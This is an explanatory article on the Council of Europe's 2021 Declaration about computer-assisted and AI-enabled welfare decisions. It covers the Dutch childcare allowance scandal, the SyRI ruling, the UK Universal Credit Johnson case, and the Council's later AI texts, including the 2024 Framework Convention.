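# The Council of Europe's 2021 Declaration on AI and Computer-Assisted Decisions in the Social Safety Net

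## Automated welfare decisions in Europe before 2021

On 17 March 2021 the Committee of Ministers of the Council of Europe adopted *The risks of computer-assisted or artificial-intelligence-enabled decision making* (2021), a two-page Declaration on the use of computers and artificial intelligence (AI) in the social safety net, meaning the benefits, assistance and social services that protect people from poverty. The ministers warned governments that software used to grant, manage or withdraw this support can wrongly deprive people of it. The Declaration is not binding and names no country, but by then courts and inquiries in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom had examined several systems of this kind.

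### The Council of Europe and its legal forms

The Council of Europe is an intergovernmental organisation in Strasbourg, founded in 1949 to promote human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is separate from the European Union, though its members include all 27 EU countries, as well as the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland, Turkey and Ukraine. In March 2021 it had 47 members (46 since it expelled Russia in 2022). Unlike the EU, it cannot pass laws that apply directly inside its member states. Its decision-making body is the Committee of Ministers, which consists of the members' foreign ministers. Their deputies, who are diplomats posted to Strasbourg, do most of the Committee's work, and the Committee adopted the Declaration at a deputies' meeting.

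Two Council of Europe treaties matter for welfare. The European Convention on Human Rights covers mainly civil and political rights, such as a fair trial and respect for private life. People who have exhausted their national courts can take a state to the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind that state. The European Social Charter covers social rights, including social security and social assistance, but its enforcement is weaker. States choose, within limits, which of its articles to accept. A panel of independent experts, the European Committee of Social Rights, monitors compliance through national reports and, where a state has agreed to it, through complaints from trade unions and other organisations. Individuals cannot bring a case under the Charter, so a claimant who wants a binding judgment from the Court must use the Convention. Because the Convention contains no general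 right to a benefit, the claimant has to argue from privacy, property or discrimination.

A treaty binds the states that ratify it. A recommendation is the Committee's non-binding policy advice to governments, though the organisation's Statute lets the Committee ask them what they have done about it. In a declaration, the Committee only states a common position or raises an alarm. Governments have no legal obligation to follow the 2021 declaration, and it provides no procedure for asking why they have not. It could still matter indirectly, since the European Court of Human Rights sometimes cites non-binding texts when it interprets the Convention.

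### The Dutch childcare allowance

The largest of the earlier cases is the Dutch childcare allowance affair. The fullest account from within the Council of Europe is the *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) by the Venice Commission, the organisation's advisory body of constitutional lawyers. It dates from October 2021, seven months after the Declaration, so the ministers cannot have relied on it. But most of its facts were public before the Declaration, because the Commission drew on a Dutch ombudsman's report of 2017, a data protection report of July 2020 and a parliamentary inquiry of December 2020.

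A 2005 law lets Dutch parents who work or study recover part of what they pay for childcare. The share runs from a third for high earners to 96% for the poorest families, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Parents estimated their costs for the coming year, and the tax administration's benefits office paid them an advance on that estimate with very little checking. It verified the claims later, sometimes years later. Parents had to pay part of the bill themselves and be able to prove it with bank statements. Paying in advance got money to families quickly, but it made later demands for repayment more or less certain, many of them to people who had already spent the money.

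In 2013 it emerged that a criminal group had been bringing people to the Netherlands, registering them at Dutch addresses, claiming housing and healthcare allowances in their names and sending them home. Politicians and the public pressed for a stricter approach to allowances in general, although the fraud had not targeted childcare allowance, and the tax administration adopted one.

The Dutch benefits office used a risk-scoring system, software that ranks claimants by their estimated likelihood of error or fraud. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority, describes the system. The authority, which inspected the files, dates the model to 2013, while the Venice Commission connects it with a 2011 IT system. Staff trained the model on past applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect,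 which produced a scorecard that gave points for several dozen indicators, including the distance between the home and the nursery. Each month the software scored applications between 0 and 1, with higher scores for those that looked more like past incorrect ones, and passed the hundred highest to officials for a manual check. In another statement to investigators, the benefits office said that officials in principle checked everything above 0.8, and then the next highest scores.

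The model used Dutch citizenship as one of its indicators and raised the score of applicants who lacked it. The head of the benefits office told investigators that lacking citizenship alone could never produce a high score. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could document the indicator from March 2016, though the tax administration dated it to 2013. It remained in the model until October 2018, when retraining showed that it no longer predicted anything. The authority found its use unlawful and discriminatory. A foreigner's right to the allowance depends on lawful residence, which the model did not use, and the office could have used less intrusive data. The Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021) confirms that the Dutch state secretary for finance accepted these conclusions when sending the report to parliament in July 2020.

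Evidence from the data protection authority shows that an official reviewed each selected file but could not see which indicators had produced the score, and so did not know why the file had been selected. This contradicts a case note from the University of Antwerp, which describes the administration as stopping allowances with no human assessment. A high score could delay payment and usually led to a demand for documents. Amnesty International found that parents who asked which document was missing or wrong often got no answer.

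The repayment rule turned such a check into a disaster. Under Article 26 of the 2005 law, a parent whose allowance the office revised downwards "shall owe the entire amount of the recovery". The tax administration took what became known as the "all or nothing" approach and reclaimed the whole year's allowance if a parent could not prove the hours of care used or had not paid the full personal contribution. The article can also be read as requiring parents to repay only the amount overpaid. Under the tax administration's approach, a hypothetical parent who had received 10,000 euros and could not document 500 euros of her own contribution owed the full 10,000. In some real cases the annual sum was around 30,000 euros, and the office could go back five years.

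In 2009 the State Advocate, the government's own lawyer, advised the administration to take a milder approach to parents who had not paid their contribution, by setting a lower allowance and then assessing each case individually, but the administration did not follow this advice. The law also offered little relief, because parliament had included only a narrow hardship clause, about the effects of an asset test. The advisory arm of the Dutch Council of State (a national body, unrelated to the Council of Europe) had warned against passing the law without a proper hardship clause. The Council for the Judiciary, also consulted, feared that such a clause would lead to a very large number of appeals.

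The office also labelled some parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, and these parents lost the right to repay their debt in instalments. According to Amnesty International, the office applied this label by default to supposed fraudsters who owed more than 3,000 euros, to get through thousands of requests for payment plans. Some 25,000 to 35,000 people received the label between 2012 and 2019. The Venice Commission, citing the parliamentary inquiry, reports that it was unjustified in 94% of these cases because officials had not properly recorded a reason, had no clear evidence, or had not told the parents the grounds.

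Some parents won in the lower courts. The tax administration appealed to the judicial arm of the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, which upheld "all or nothing" for years. It reasoned that the general Dutch rule on proportionality applies only where a statute leaves the administration some discretion, and that parliament had deliberately left none in this one. On 23 October 2019 the court reversed itself in two judgments and applied proportionality. Parliament widened the hardship clause in the summer of 2020. The inquiry committee reported that December that legislators, administrators and judges had all breached basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned on 15 January 2021, two months before the Committee of Ministers adopted its Declaration.

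### How much of the harm came from the model

The evidence gives the algorithm a smaller role in the affair than accounts often do. The model influenced whom officials examined, and it unfairly made non-Dutch parents more likely to face a delayed payment and a demand for papers. The consequences of a missing paper came from Article 26, the tax administration's reading of it and the courts that accepted that reading. With the law applied this way, even a neutral selection would have ruined other families for the same mistakes. Under a proportionate law, a parent picked out because of her citizenship would still have suffered discrimination, but she would probably not have lost her home over a missing bank statement.

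At a hundred applications a month, the model would have sent officials about 8,400 files between 2013 and 2019, well short of the 25,000 to 35,000 people labelled malicious or grossly negligent. The comparison is rough, since the monthly figure may not have held throughout and the two counts may not cover quite the same benefits, but it also suggests that many of these people came under suspicion by other routes. At least where officials applied the label by default, they based it on the sum owed, not on a learned score.

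Officials also discriminated without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, staff searched their databases for applicants with that nationality and investigated all 6,047 of them. A special anti-fraud team assumed that 80% of the recipients in a group were "bad". It stopped the allowances of whole groups of parents attached to one childminding agency, where it eventually found no fraud.

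The Venice Commission wrote that one may argue the root cause of the Dutch scandal was the lack of discretion in the law, made worse by the authorities' choice to interpret it harshly. It is not wholly consistent on this, since elsewhere it writes that the wording of Article 26 did require recovery of the entire allowance. It also says it cannot establish causal links. Its comparison with Norway is perhaps more informative, because no algorithm plays any part in the Commission's account of that case. The Norwegian welfare administration misapplied European rules on staying abroad for years and wrongly reclaimed benefits from many people, some of whom went to prison. Amnesty International, the sternest critic of the Dutch model, calls the model a "small but important" aspect of the scandal.

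Still, the two kinds of harm are hard to separate. Staff trained the model on applications that colleagues had earlier classed as incorrect, so any severity or prejudice in those judgments could pass into the scores. Officials who could not see the reason for a score could not explain it to parents, who then had to prove their innocence without knowing what they were accused of.

### SyRI

The Hague District Court had already struck down a second Dutch system, often confused with the first, on 5 February 2020. (Some databases give 6 March 2020, the date the English text was published.) SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) was a legal and technical framework that let public bodies pool their files to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. The judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), explains how it worked.

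Two or more bodies, such as a municipality, the tax administration, the immigration service or the labour inspectorate, asked the minister of social affairs to run a project. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, property, housing, debts, education, pensions and health insurance. The judges found it hard to imagine any personal data that would not qualify. A processing agency merged the files, replaced names with codes and checked the result against a risk model. Each indicator carried points, more for rarer circumstances, and a total above a preset threshold counted as a potential hit. The government gave the example of a person who drew social assistance as a single householder and a healthcare allowance as half of a married couple. The agency then restored the names behind the hits and passed them to government analysts, who decided whose cases deserved investigation.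 The resulting "risk report" could stay in a register for two years, and the person concerned would not automatically hear of it.

Civil society groups and a trade union federation argued that SyRI violated Article 8 of the Convention, the right to respect for private life. An interference with that right must serve a legitimate aim and be necessary in a democratic society. The Hague District Court accepted the aim and agreed that fraud was serious enough to justify some such instrument, but it found SyRI disproportionate. The government had kept the indicators and the risk model secret, arguing that people would otherwise adapt their behaviour, so neither the judges nor the people scored could check whether a hit was well founded. No independent body reviewed in advance whether a project needed all the data it used. The judges also saw a risk that applying risk profiles to such large amounts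 of data would lead to unintended bias against poorer people or those with a migration background, and they could not tell whether the safeguards addressed this risk because the model was secret. Officials had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, but the judges did not think this was necessarily a violation in itself.

The court held that a state may not score its residents on this scale by a method that no one can inspect. This is narrower than the ruling's reputation suggests, since the judges did not find that SyRI had in fact discriminated or that it used machine learning. The government described SyRI as a simple decision tree. The court could not verify this, but it assumed that no deep learning was in use, while noting that the legislation allowed it. The type of algorithm hardly mattered to the court's conclusion. The court also left open whether SyRI breached the EU's data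 protection rules.

### Johnson and the Universal Credit calculation

Automated welfare decisions can rely on simple technology, as the British case shows. Universal Credit is the United Kingdom's main benefit for people on low incomes, in or out of work, and a computer recalculates each award every month from the wages that employers report to the tax authority. In *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors*, which the Court of Appeal decided on 22 June 2020, four working single mothers challenged the method of calculation. The calculation involved no AI, although lists of AI cases sometimes include Johnson. Regulations fixed the steps in advance, and the computer added up the figures it received.

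The problem arose from how paydays fell within monthly assessment periods, which start on the day of the month on which the claimant first claimed. Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady, had claimed on 31 August 2017, so her periods ran from the last day of one month to the last day but one of the next. Her employer paid her on the last working day of the month. Because 30 June 2018 was a Saturday, her June salary would arrive on Friday 29 June, in the same period as the salary paid on 31 May. The computer would then count two salaries in that period and none in the next.

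This did not even out, because some claimants may earn a certain amount, the work allowance, before their benefit starts to fall. At the rates in the judgment, the allowance for a parent in Ms Johnson's position was £292 a month, and each pound earned above it reduced the award by 63 pence. In an ordinary month, her pay of £472 led to a deduction of 63% of £180, or about £113, for a total of £227 over two months. When both salaries fell in one period, the deduction was 63% of £652, or about £411, and the allowance for the empty period went unused. She lost £184 each time this happened and also had to budget around a fluctuating income.

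The government defended the rule partly by arguing that millions of automated calculations a month need clear inputs, and that the system could not check which month a salary really belonged to. The High Court had got round this by reading the regulations as requiring an adjustment. The Court of Appeal instead held that the minister's failure to provide another method of calculation for such claimants was irrational, which in English public law makes a decision unlawful. Hall describes the ruling in *UC and ‘double payment’ of wages*, a commentary from the Child Poverty Action Group, whose lawyers acted for three of the four women. Three days after the ruling, a junior minister told parliament that the government would not appeal, in the debate published as the House of Commons' *Universal Credit* (2020). In October 2020 the government laid new regulations that let officials move a reported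 salary into a different period, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*.

### The UN report on the digital welfare state

Philip Alston, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, had already treated systems like these as a single phenomenon, which he called the digital welfare state. His October 2019 report to the General Assembly (A/74/493) describes the growing use of data and software to check claimants' identity, decide on eligibility, calculate payments and look for fraud. He argued that governments were using automation more to control poor people than to help them. He made the same argument in a brief to the judges in The Hague, describing SyRI as a significant potential threat to human rights, "in particular for the poorest in society" (quoted by the American Society of International Law, ASIL). After the ruling,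 he said it was one of the first times a court anywhere had, on human rights grounds, stopped welfare authorities from using such technology, in a statement published by Scoop as *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts*.

Alston's category included plain calculation as well as prediction, so it covers both Ms Johnson's payslips and the Dutch risk model. The ministers' phrase "computer-assisted or AI-enabled" is equally broad. Only the drafting record can show whether the ministers had his report or any of these cases in mind.

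## How the Declaration was drafted and what it says

The Declaration came from the social policy side of the Council of Europe. The European Social Cohesion Platform (PECS), a committee of national social policy officials, handled the draft, which its secretariat had prepared. The organisation's AI specialists saw it late. Their committee, the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), which the ministers had set up in 2019 to examine a legal framework for AI, settled its comments less than three weeks before the Declaration was adopted.

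### From PECS to the ministers

Drafting probably began between the autumn of 2019 and the summer of 2020. When PECS met in Rome in October 2019, it was finishing another draft declaration, on child poverty, and the Council of Europe's *European Social Cohesion Platform (PECS) Abridged report of the 4th meeting* (2019) does not mention a text on AI. The AI text is listed for a "final exchange of views" and possible approval in the Council of Europe's *European Social Cohesion Platform (PECS) Fifth Meeting Agenda* (2020), dated 9 September 2020. The word "final" implies that members had already discussed the draft, perhaps in writing. Covid-19 had forced PECS to postpone the fifth meeting from April to 24 and 25 September 2020, according to the Council of Europe's *5th meeting of the European Social Cohesion Platform* (2020).

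Neither the agenda nor the later meeting reports name a government or official who proposed the text, or give a reason for it. The closest thing to a reason is the committee's mandate for 2020 and 2021, set out in the Council of Europe's *European Social Cohesion Platform (PECS)*. The mandate required PECS to examine new challenges to social cohesion, including "digitalisation and IT developments", and to prepare a study of their effect on social rights, but it did not call for a declaration. The secretariat may simply have applied part of the mandate in a form that PECS had just used for child poverty.

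By mid-December 2020 the draft had reached the ministers' rapporteur group on social and health questions, one of the groups that prepare the deputies' decisions. The group sent it to CAHAI for consultation before approving it, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2021). CAHAI's timetable allotted five minutes to the item, as shown in the Council of Europe's *Abridged Meeting Report* (2020). CAHAI scheduled another 15 minutes for it on 26 February 2021 and instructed its secretariat to send the ministers its comments "as amended", according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Meeting Report* (2021). The deputies adopted the Declaration at their 1399th meeting on 17 March 2021.

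CAHAI put its comments in a separate document, CAHAI(2021)01. The meeting reports do not summarise the comments or show what the ministers changed as a result. CAHAI may have written or reworked the Declaration's fifth point, which asks for "responsibility and accountability processes" and applies them to "AI actors". It is the only one of the six points to mention AI systems without computer-assisted ones. At their December meeting, CAHAI's members had argued over whether their own study for a future treaty should refer to "accountability" or "responsibility". Russia's delegation held that the two are legally different, and the committee decided to use both where necessary. The report of that meeting also uses the expression "AI actors". However, these were common terms in AI policy, and PECS could have picked them up on its own.

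None of these agendas and reports mentions the Dutch childcare allowance affair, SyRI, Johnson or any other welfare case. The climax of the Dutch scandal cannot have prompted the draft, because PECS had it ready for possible approval in September 2020, before the parliamentary inquiry reported in December and the government resigned in January 2021. Those events may still have eased the text's passage or affected late amendments. Philip Alston's UN report of October 2019 and the SyRI judgment of February 2020 came early enough to have prompted the draft. Officials working on social rights in Strasbourg probably knew of at least one of them, but the ministers cite neither.

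The Dutch government took part in CAHAI's work, and at the December meeting its delegation argued that states should be allowed to automate routine administrative decisions. The delegation was commenting on the treaty study, which discussed a right not to be subject to automated decisions. There is no sign that it raised the same point about the draft Declaration.

### The argument of the preamble

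About two thirds of the Declaration is preamble. It opens with the claim that human rights depend on one another, and that social and economic rights are "enabling elements" for civil and political ones. For example, a woman who loses her home after her benefit stops may find it harder to vote, receive letters from a court or keep her family together. The claim matters in practice because only the European Convention has a court that can bind states, so a government should worry more about a welfare error if it can also damage civil and political rights. The ministers assert the connection without citing a judgment or describing how the damage occurs.

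The ministers then list the possible benefits of automation: better and faster service, lower administrative costs, more transparency, help in detecting anomalies or fraud, and less risk of corruption. They also list a lack of transparency among the dangers. Both can be true because software that applies a published rule in the same way to everyone can be easier to check than the practices of many local offices, while a secret risk model is harder to check than either.

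The Declaration first warns of simple error. Software may contain code that, "depending on its characteristics or training processes", wrongly reduces or denies a benefit. This covers fixed rules with faulty characteristics, such as the Universal Credit calculation, and models like the Dutch one, which learn from past cases and can go wrong through their training.

The ministers next warn that systems can repeat entrenched discrimination, "including as regards women", and can affect people in low-skilled and badly paid jobs. They mention neither nationality nor ethnic origin, although citizenship or migration background had come up in both Dutch cases by the summer of 2020. The omission is weak evidence that the drafters did not have the Dutch affair in mind. The wording fits the four working mothers in Johnson better, but it is too general to prove a link to that case.

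Perhaps the most useful part of the preamble concerns speed. Wrong decisions can cause immediate destitution or homelessness, and if authorities enforce them too quickly, the damage can persist "even if a mistake is remedied promptly". Suppose an office stops a tenant's housing benefit by mistake and pays the arrears three months later. By then the tenant may have missed three rent payments and lost the flat. A successful appeal afterwards would not undo this, so an authority also needs a way to delay the consequences of a decision while it checks for a mistake.

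The ministers cite two of their own recommendations to show that such harm conflicts with existing commitments. Rec(2000)3 called on states to recognise a right to the satisfaction of basic material needs for people in extreme hardship, covering at least food, clothing, shelter and basic medical care. This right should be individual, universal and enforceable, which in ordinary legal terms means that each person holds it and can insist on it before an authority or a court. An office that leaves someone without food or shelter therefore fails to meet this minimum, whatever a computer concludes about that person's entitlement.

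The ministers cite Rec(2003)19, on improving access to social rights, by title without saying which part of it is at stake. People can be entitled to a benefit and still not get it because they cannot work out the procedure or find anyone to correct an error. An automated system can obstruct access in this way even where the law is generous.

The ministers use both recommendations cautiously, saying that the result of hasty enforcement "may be in opposition to" their objectives. They say only that such decisions would "raise questions" about respect for the binding Social Charter, and they name none of its articles. The AI text also contains no figures or examples. The child poverty draft that PECS had approved in 2019 was much more specific. It cited Articles 16, 17 and 30 of the Charter and gave figures for poverty among children and adults.

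### The six points

The six points take up less than a page and contain very little detail on how to carry them out, so most of the practical steps below are interpretation.

The first point concerns the risk to human rights when authorities use software to manage, award or withdraw benefits and "no qualified supervision is guaranteed". An authority would first have to find out where software influences its decisions, which may be difficult if scores, automatic reminders and payment stops have accumulated over many years. It would then need to put someone in charge of each system who understands both the software and the benefit rules, and who has the power to suspend the system. The word "guaranteed" suggests that this person should be in place before the system goes live. The ministers do not say what makes a supervisor qualified.

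Under the second point, authorities should follow five principles in developing and running their systems: legal certainty, legality, data quality, non-discrimination and transparency. Legal certainty means that claimants can tell in advance how the rules will apply to them. Legality requires a legal basis for both the decision and the use of the data. Data quality would require an office to check its records before acting on them and, if the system learns from past decisions, to check those decisions too. Non-discrimination requires comparing how often the software selects people from different groups and how often it is wrong about them. Transparency is the vaguest of the five, because the ministers do not say who should be able to see what. An authority could publish a general description of its risk model, keep the indicators secret and claim to have complied. Under the same point, the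 systems' users, presumably the officials who work with them, should receive regular training.

The third point, on human oversight, overlaps with the first. Supervision could sensibly be read as covering the system as a whole and oversight as covering the decisions it produces, though the text does not make this distinction. An authority would need officials who can see why the software reached its result, have time to examine the file and are free to overrule the software. The text does not specify whether they must review a decision before it takes effect, or whether they must review every case. Individual review makes sense before an office withdraws someone's only income, but it is hardly possible for the millions of monthly calculations in Universal Credit. There, staff would have to examine samples and give claimants an easy way to report strange results. The ministers do not discuss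 whether human reviewers catch many errors.

Next the ministers ask for "effective arrangements" to protect vulnerable people from serious or irreparable harm, including destitution and homelessness. This is the most substantive point, and it follows from the preamble's argument about speed. An office might keep paying a minimum amount during a dispute, check whether a family has other income before it stops a payment, or limit how much debt it collects each month. The point covers harm from "the implementation" of a decision, whether or not the decision is wrong. Read literally, it would also protect a family about to become homeless because of a lawful and correctly calculated demand for repayment. Such protection costs money, since an office that continues payments during disputes will sometimes pay people who were not entitled and never recover the money. The ministers do not discuss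 how to weigh that cost.

The fifth point calls for responsibility and accountability processes for those who design, develop, deploy or evaluate AI systems. An authority that buys software would have to specify in the contract who is responsible for which faults, and keep records of the data, versions and changes so that faults can be traced. The processes should apply when someone breaks a legal norm or when "any unjust harm occurs", so a supplier or agency could not avoid them merely by showing that the system was lawful. Because the point includes "evaluating", they also cover auditors who approve a bad system. But since the point refers only to AI, it may not cover those responsible for an ordinary payment program.

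Finally, the ministers want a "proactive approach" so that people affected by these decisions, especially those in extreme deprivation, can assert their rights and seek remedies. They "shall" receive an explanation suited to the context and the audience, the only use of "shall" in the six points. The explanation should at least let a person understand and challenge a decision that an AI system has "informed or made" and that affects her legal position or substantially affects her life. An office would have to send the explanation with the decision, in language the claimant can follow. It would need to state the facts used, which of them decided the result, what part the software played, and where and by when to appeal.

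The phrase "informed or made" is valuable because it stops an authority from avoiding the duty by having an official sign off a computer's suggestion. It is less clear whether the duty covers selection for an investigation. A Dutch parent whose high score delayed her allowance had suffered a substantial effect, but a person who only appeared in the SyRI register had perhaps not yet been the subject of any decision, and might have no claim to an explanation.

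The Council of Europe's announcement on the day of adoption, *Committee of Ministers* (2021), listed four of the points but left out the last two, which called for accountability for those who build the systems and explanations for claimants.

### What the wording leaves out

The Committee "draws the attention" of member states to these matters but does not recommend, invite or encourage any action. It could have used stronger language in a declaration. According to the Council of Europe's report, the 2019 draft on child poverty had the Committee invite states "to consider concrete measures", encourage them to improve child welfare services, and invite them to consider child-impact assessments.

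The Declaration does not call for an impact assessment before an authority introduces a system, and it does not ban any use of software. It proposes no public register, so a claimant may have no way to learn that a system exists. It also proposes no reporting by governments, so the Committee has no regular way to learn what they have done. At least two of these ideas, bans and impact assessments, were familiar to the people consulted. At CAHAI's December meeting, participants generally agreed that the treaty study should contain "red lines", and the UN human rights office said that human rights impact assessments were needed. The Council of Europe's report of the meeting does not connect either idea with the draft Declaration.

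The Declaration also defines neither "computer-assisted" nor "AI-enabled". CAHAI was having trouble with the same problem. Spain wanted to leave the definition of AI open, and Switzerland thought "automated decision-making procedures" might be easier to define. Using both terms avoids the difficulty because together they cover almost everything, including a learned risk score, a fixed formula and arguably an official's database search. This breadth is an advantage, because a government cannot escape the warning by arguing that its software is too simple to count as AI. Unfortunately, the fifth point and the part of the sixth that describes the explanation refer only to AI systems, so on a strict reading Danielle Johnson would have had no claim to an explanation under the Declaration. The narrower wording is probably careless drafting, since nothing in the preamble suggests a reason for treating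 her differently.

As far as these records show, the Declaration was first cited in a reply to the Parliamentary Assembly. The Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, had asked for a binding European instrument on AI that would also protect social rights at work. In its reply of June 2021, published as the Council of Europe's *Artificial intelligence and labour markets* (2021), the Committee referred to CAHAI's continuing work on a possible legal framework. It then noted the Declaration's "relevance in this context" but did not say what the Declaration meant for workers.

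### The six points applied to the Dutch case

The Dutch benefits office would have avoided much of what went wrong if it had followed the six points from 2013 onward. The second point deals most directly with the risk model. A non-discrimination check should have removed citizenship as an indicator, and so should a legality check, since the right to the allowance did not depend on citizenship. A check of data quality would have required someone to ask whether the past files marked "incorrect" were reliable examples to learn from. If a database search counts as computer assistance, the point also covers the search for applicants of Ghanaian nationality, which involved no model.

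Officials at the office reviewed the files but could not see why the software had selected them, so the oversight was nominal and would fail the first and third points. The sixth point would have helped parents who asked which document was missing and got no answer. Some of them could presumably have supplied it and resolved the matter.

The fourth point would have mattered most to parents already in debt. The office refused payment plans largely because of its own practice. If it had taken irreparable harm seriously, it would have offered instalments and considered what a family could afford. However, the point applies only where the demand results from a computer-assisted decision. That is easy to argue for a file the model had selected, but harder for the groups of parents whom the anti-fraud team pursued on its own suspicions.

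Legality, the principle one would expect to protect claimants, was of little use against the "all or nothing" recovery, because the highest court accepted the tax administration's reading of Article 26 until October 2019. Better training and full access to the file would not have changed the figure an official reached. The fifth point would have exposed whoever approved the citizenship indicator, but it does not cover the legislators and judges whom the parliamentary inquiry also blamed.

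The Declaration does not mention proportionality, the requirement that a measure should not burden people more than its purpose justifies, although the SyRI judgment and the Dutch court's change of approach in 2019 both depended on it. The ministers wrote about how authorities reach and carry out decisions, but did not address whether the underlying benefit rules were fair.

Under the six points, the software would not have used citizenship to pick out the hypothetical parent who owed 10,000 euros over an undocumented 500. She would have known which paper was missing, an informed official would have looked at her file, and she could have paid in instalments. If she had kept the receipt, she would have owed nothing. If she had never paid the 500 euros, the office would still have demanded 10,000, and before October 2019 she would probably have lost her appeal. Reducing that sum would have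 required the tax administration to follow the State Advocate's advice, or parliament or the courts to change the rule.

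## The Committee of Ministers' AI texts from 2019 to 2026

Eleven months before adopting the Declaration, the Committee of Ministers adopted a more demanding Recommendation on algorithms, with far more detailed advice and several safeguards that the Declaration lacks. The Committee has since adopted a treaty on AI and further recommendations on particular subjects. Of these texts, only the treaty can bind a government, and it was not yet in force by late 2026.

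### The 2019 declaration on manipulation

In February 2019 the Committee adopted a declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes, such as the use of personal data to influence how people think, shop and vote. It is not binding and contains no requests to authorities that calculate benefits. According to Digital Watch's *Council of Europe adopts declaration on manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes*, the ministers called on states to consider extra protection against the targeted use of data, invited them to hold public debates on where persuasion becomes manipulation, and encouraged them to promote digital literacy. These requests distinguish the 2019 declaration from the 2021 welfare text, in which the ministers only drew attention to problems.

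### The 2020 Recommendation on algorithmic systems

On 8 April 2020 the deputies adopted their most detailed advice, the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1* (2020). It is not binding either, but it asks governments to check their laws and practices against a long set of guidelines and to report regularly, at home and within the Committee, on what they have done. It covers "algorithmic systems" in the public and private sectors, whether or not they learn from data, so it applies to both the Dutch risk model and the Universal Credit calculation.

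The ministers mention welfare only once in the 2020 text, in a list of public services that governments should consult, and they put economic and social rights at the end of a list of rights at risk. But the guidelines treat the risk as higher when a state uses a system to deliver a public service and people cannot opt out. This applies to most welfare software, since claimants have no other benefits office to apply to.

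The 2020 guidelines are more concrete about human oversight than the Declaration. States should refuse a system if its opacity makes human control impractical, or if using it carries a high risk of irreversible damage. The Dutch benefits office could hardly have defended its practice under this rule, because its officials reviewed files without seeing why the software had picked them. The office could have fixed this by showing them the indicators. Under the guidelines, independent institutions should also track the number and type of challenges to each public system, publish the information and ensure that the results lead to improvements. A body that did this for the Dutch childcare allowance might have noticed the pattern of challenges years before the parliamentary inquiry.

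The biggest gap between the two texts is impact assessment, which the Declaration does not mention. Under the 2020 guidelines, states should make human rights impact assessments mandatory for all high-risk systems. An authority should carry one out before it buys a system, again during development, and regularly once the system is running. Independent experts should review the assessments of high-risk systems, and the public should be able to read those done by or for the state. If an assessment shows a serious risk that the authority cannot reduce, it should not use the system. The guidelines also recommend testing a public system against alternatives. A trial of Universal Credit with ordinary paydays would probably have revealed the double-salary problem before Danielle Johnson did.

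The two texts differ less on explanation, but the difference matters for fraud detection. The Declaration promises an explanation of a decision that an AI system has "informed or made", which may not cover someone whom software has only selected for investigation. The Council of Europe's 2020 text expressly includes "selection processes". Under that text, people should be able to recognise from the first contact that an algorithm is involved, and the authority should then explain that the system exists, how it works, the reasoning behind it and what may result. Someone in the SyRI register would have had a much better claim to an explanation under this rule.

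The Declaration's sixth point says claimants should be able to seek remedies but doesn't describe any. The 2020 guidelines call for an opportunity to be heard, a thorough review and the possibility of a non-automated decision. People should not be able to waive their right to these, and the authority should provide contact points and hotlines. States should also provide independent courts or other bodies for claims that an algorithm has violated rights under the European Convention. This last provision is weaker for benefit claimants than it looks, because a woman whose payment the computer has miscalculated might struggle to describe the error as a breach of the Convention. She could still use the review procedure.

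### What the Declaration adds

The Declaration fills part of this gap by treating social rights as human rights in their own right and linking them to the European Social Charter. Its argument about destitution is more original. The 2020 guidelines treat irreversible damage as a reason not to introduce a system, but the ministers did not consider what should happen to a particular family while officials check a decision that may be wrong. A benefits office could comply with every rule on review and still stop the family's rent money in the meantime. The Declaration's fourth point, on protection from serious or irreparable harm, addresses this situation.

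The two texts would therefore work well together, but the 2021 Declaration does not cite the 2020 Recommendation. CAHAI knew the Recommendation well, since it used its definition of algorithmic systems in the feasibility study for the treaty. CAHAI may have suggested a reference in its comments on the draft Declaration, but the ministers did not add one. As a result, a benefits official who reads only the Declaration would not learn from it that detailed guidance exists.

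### Recommendations on profiling, prisons and education

In November 2021 the Committee adopted a recommendation on profiling, CM/Rec(2021)8, as non-binding guidance on data protection. It defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as her economic situation. This covers a fraud score for a benefit claimant, but probably not a program that only adds up wages. Under the recommendation, an authority should tell people that it profiles them and be able to explain the reasoning behind the result. It should not normally base a decision with serious effects on a profile alone without considering the person's views.

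CM/Rec(2024)5, of October 2024, deals with AI in prison and probation services and with the companies that build systems for them. It is also non-binding and contains no recommendations for welfare authorities. On 4 September 2026 the Committee adopted another sectoral recommendation, on education and AI, as Cuomo reports in *Council of Europe places education at the heart of response* (2026).

These sectoral texts fit a plan that the foreign ministers made in Hamburg in May 2021, two months after the Declaration. The ministers gave priority to a legal framework for AI and asked their deputies to focus on a general binding treaty, with additional instruments for specific sectors, according to the Council of Europe's *Need for democratic governance of artificial intelligence* (2021). The Committee has since adopted recommendations on prisons and education. Welfare still appears to have only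 the Declaration, which is a weaker legal form than a recommendation.

### The Framework Convention

The Committee adopted the Framework Convention, a general treaty on AI, on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature on 5 September 2024. Article 3 requires each party to apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, such as a company that runs a fraud-detection model for a benefits office. For other private actors, a party can either apply the treaty's obligations or take other suitable measures.

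The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) summarises the main duties. Parties must provide for transparency and oversight, repeatedly assess and reduce risks to human rights over a system's life, and ensure people have effective remedies. They must also consider whether some uses call for a ban or moratorium, and set up or designate a body to oversee compliance. The Declaration contains no duty to assess risks, consider bans or set up such a body.

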